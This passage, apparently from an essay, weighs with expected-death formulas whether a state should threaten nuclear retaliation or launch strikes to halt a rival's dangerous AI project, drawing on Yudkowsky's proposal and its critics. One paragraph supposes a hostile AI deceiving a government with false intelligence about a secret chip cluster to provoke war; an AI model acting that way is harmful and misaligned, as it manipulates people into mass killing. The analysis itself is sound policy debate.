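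But a nuclear war might also deprive humanity of its future. Survivors might starve, fight over what remained, or never rebuild an advanced society. When the future outweighs everything else, *W* hardly matters, and the important number is the chance that retaliation would cause a permanent collapse. No one has good evidence for the probabilities involved, but if *e* is 50 per cent, *c* is 10 per cent and retaliation is certain, the threat helps only if the chance of collapse is below about 11 per cent. If *c* is 1 per cent, that chance must be below about 1 per cent.

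Some people also object to counting future people at all. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. Someone who never exists cannot be deprived of anything. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8.3 billion people and ruins their plans, including their hopes for their children, and the original calculation stands. Most people find this too narrow, since it implies that little would be lost if the last generation painlessly chose to have no children. But many would still give less weight to a person who might exist in a million years than to someone an attack would kill tomorrow.

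The size of the future is also uncertain because something else may kill everyone later, even if we prevent an AI catastrophe this year. If other dangers add up to a 10 per cent chance of extinction every century, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries. That is still long enough for the example to favour making the threat, but it is a tiny fraction of the billion years Parfit imagined.

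Counting births over the full billion years would justify too much. At the present rate there would be about 130 million billion of them, so killing 2 billion people would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of that future by one in 65 million. A government could then justify almost any atrocity with a story about how it would help humanity survive. A consequentialist can reply that large numbers deserve large weight, however uncomfortable this is. But nobody can estimate a one-in-65-million effect on the next billion years, so a government that acted on such an estimate would be guessing.

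### Error and self-deception

Even someone who accepts the formula may doubt that a government should act on it, because the result depends heavily on *c*. If retaliation is certain and the other numbers are unchanged, the threat adds 485 million expected deaths when *c* is 10 per cent and prevents 30 million when *c* is 20 per cent. Both values of *c* are within the range that well-informed people give. Hinton acknowledges that such estimates are gut feelings, and A's leaders would be relying on them to decide whether to threaten a massacre.

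They would also seldom be neutral. A government that wants to hold B back for commercial or military reasons can easily find an expert with a suitably high estimate, and its officials may come to believe it sincerely. If B gives in, the leaders will never learn whether its system was as dangerous as they thought. Their estimate of *e* can be biased too, since people who have decided to make a threat usually expect it to work.

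One critic of Yudkowsky's article tested that expectation by reversing the roles. In the critic's scenario, Xi Jinping gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb Silicon Valley's data centres. The critic put the chance that the Americans would comply below 1 per cent. They would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in once would bring further demands, from China and from everyone else who had seen the threat work. They would probably hide their data centres and speed up their AI research, with less attention to safety, hoping to find a defence. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war.

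If *e* is 1 per cent, *c* is 10 per cent and *W* is 2 billion, the threat lowers expected deaths only if the chance of retaliation is below about 0.5 per cent. The threat also raises *c* if it frightens B into cutting corners. If *c* rises from 10 to 12 per cent whenever B carries on, the threat increases expected deaths unless it has at least a 17 per cent chance of success, even if A never fires a missile.

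The critic was discussing airstrikes, and a nuclear threat would be more frightening but also harder to believe. A lone ultimatum without warning is also an unfavourable case. A coalition that had stopped its own AI projects and offered B the same terms and inspections would surely do better than 1 per cent. The critic replies that if a nuclear power refuses to join, the coalition's members are in much the same position as China in the example. That seems to underrate the value of having stopped first, but even ten times the critic's estimate would leave the threat in the bottom row of the table.

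The critic also doubted that anyone would need the threat. If most governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it, they could spend enormous sums on safety research and cut off a defiant country's supply of chips. The danger would then be lower than it is today, so today's estimates of *c* would be too high for a world in which governments were ready to make such threats. Kapoor and colleagues favour investing in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, and this would also lower *c* without endangering anyone. The critic conceded that Yudkowsky's policy might make sense for someone who thought extinction nearly certain, but addressed the argument to people with lower estimates.

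A hostile AI could also exploit the policy. It would only need to convince A that B had a secret cluster of chips, and A might then start a war with B. Governments similarly believed, on faulty intelligence, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People who wanted A and B to fight could use the same deception.

### If every state did the same

Any state that fears a catastrophe can do the same calculation. The danger might be a rival's research on engineered viruses, its plan to alter the climate, or its new weapon in space. Suppose ten nuclear-armed states each see a 10 per cent chance of extinction in some rival's project. Each makes a threat that has a 50 per cent chance of working and, if the rival defies it, a 25 per cent chance of being carried out. With *W* at 2 billion, each threat passes the test. But if the threats are independent, the chance that at least one state carries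 out its threat is 74 per cent.

This doesn't refute the formula, because if all ten fears were accurate, the threats would reduce the risk of extinction from 65 per cent to 40 per cent. But if states exaggerate and the true chance in each case is 1 per cent, the combined risk of extinction without threats is under 10 per cent, and the ten states have run a 74 per cent risk of nuclear attack to halve it. Exaggeration is likely, because the unilateralist's curse affects frightened states as well as developers.

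A defender of such threats could propose a stricter rule, that a state may threaten nuclear retaliation only if an independent scientific body confirms that the danger from AI is real. This would prevent many of the worst cases. It would also make nuclear threats much less necessary, since a body that both sides trusted could probably help them reach an agreement.

### The risk of doing nothing

Defenders of the threat can reply that the possibility of error also counts against doing nothing. If *c* is 10 per cent and A does nothing, the expected number of deaths is 830 million. A's leaders may be too alarmed, but they may also be too complacent, and officials deceive themselves about dangers that would be expensive to prevent at least as often as about those that justify a fight. Waiting for better evidence does not help if it arrives only when the system is out of control.

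This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that inaction is safe, but it doesn't show that A should make the threat, because A has other options. With *r* at 25 per cent, the threat in the example saves 190 million people on average compared with doing nothing. If a mutual pause, inspections and shared safety research together cut *c* from 10 to 7 per cent, they would save 249 million without threatening anyone. A's leaders would have to show that the threat added enough to these measures to justify its risks. It might well make them less effective, since B is less likely to share its research with a country that is targeting its cities.

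The case for threatening nuclear retaliation is stronger once other measures to slow AI development have failed. But Christiano hopes that governments will slow development, and they can start before anyone knows whether those measures will be enough.

### Comparison with a conventional strike

A conventional strike at nuclear risk needs a different calculation, because the danger comes from how B responds. Let *s* be the chance that the strike stops the project for good, and *x* the chance that it leads to nuclear war. The strike lowers expected deaths if *s* × *c* × *D* exceeds *x* × *W*. (This slightly overstates the cost, because some of those who died in the war would otherwise have died in the AI catastrophe.)

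We can set *s* at 60 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that the United States would back down if China attacked its AI projects. We can keep *c* at 10 per cent and set *W* at 5 billion, since both sides have nuclear weapons. If backing down means a lasting agreement that removes the danger entirely, the strike lowers expected deaths if the chance of nuclear war is below about 10 per cent. But Delaney counts a delay of only six months as success for the attacker. If such a delay lets researchers cut *c* from 10 to 9 per cent, the chance of war must be below 1 per cent. It is hard to believe that bombing a nuclear power's territory would carry so little risk.

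Delaney thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether to force a slowdown. If making superintelligence safe is nearly impossible without a long pause, forcing one could be worth some strikes and some risk of escalation. But if a nuclear winter would be bad enough and the strikes were likely enough to cause it, avoiding aggression should come first.

The strike still compares well with the punishment threat. If the threat has an even chance of working and A would carry it out half the time it failed, there is a 22.5 per cent chance that A ends up destroying a country whose system was harmless. Suppose a strike is equally likely to stop the project, and a nuclear war caused by it would kill as many people as A's retaliation. The strike would then be the less deadly policy if its chance of causing that war was below 22.5 per cent. A can also make the strike safer without making it less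 effective, by announcing its limits beforehand, choosing an isolated site and stopping its own AI work. The obvious way to make the punishment threat safer is for A to become less willing to carry it out, but the threat stops working if B notices.
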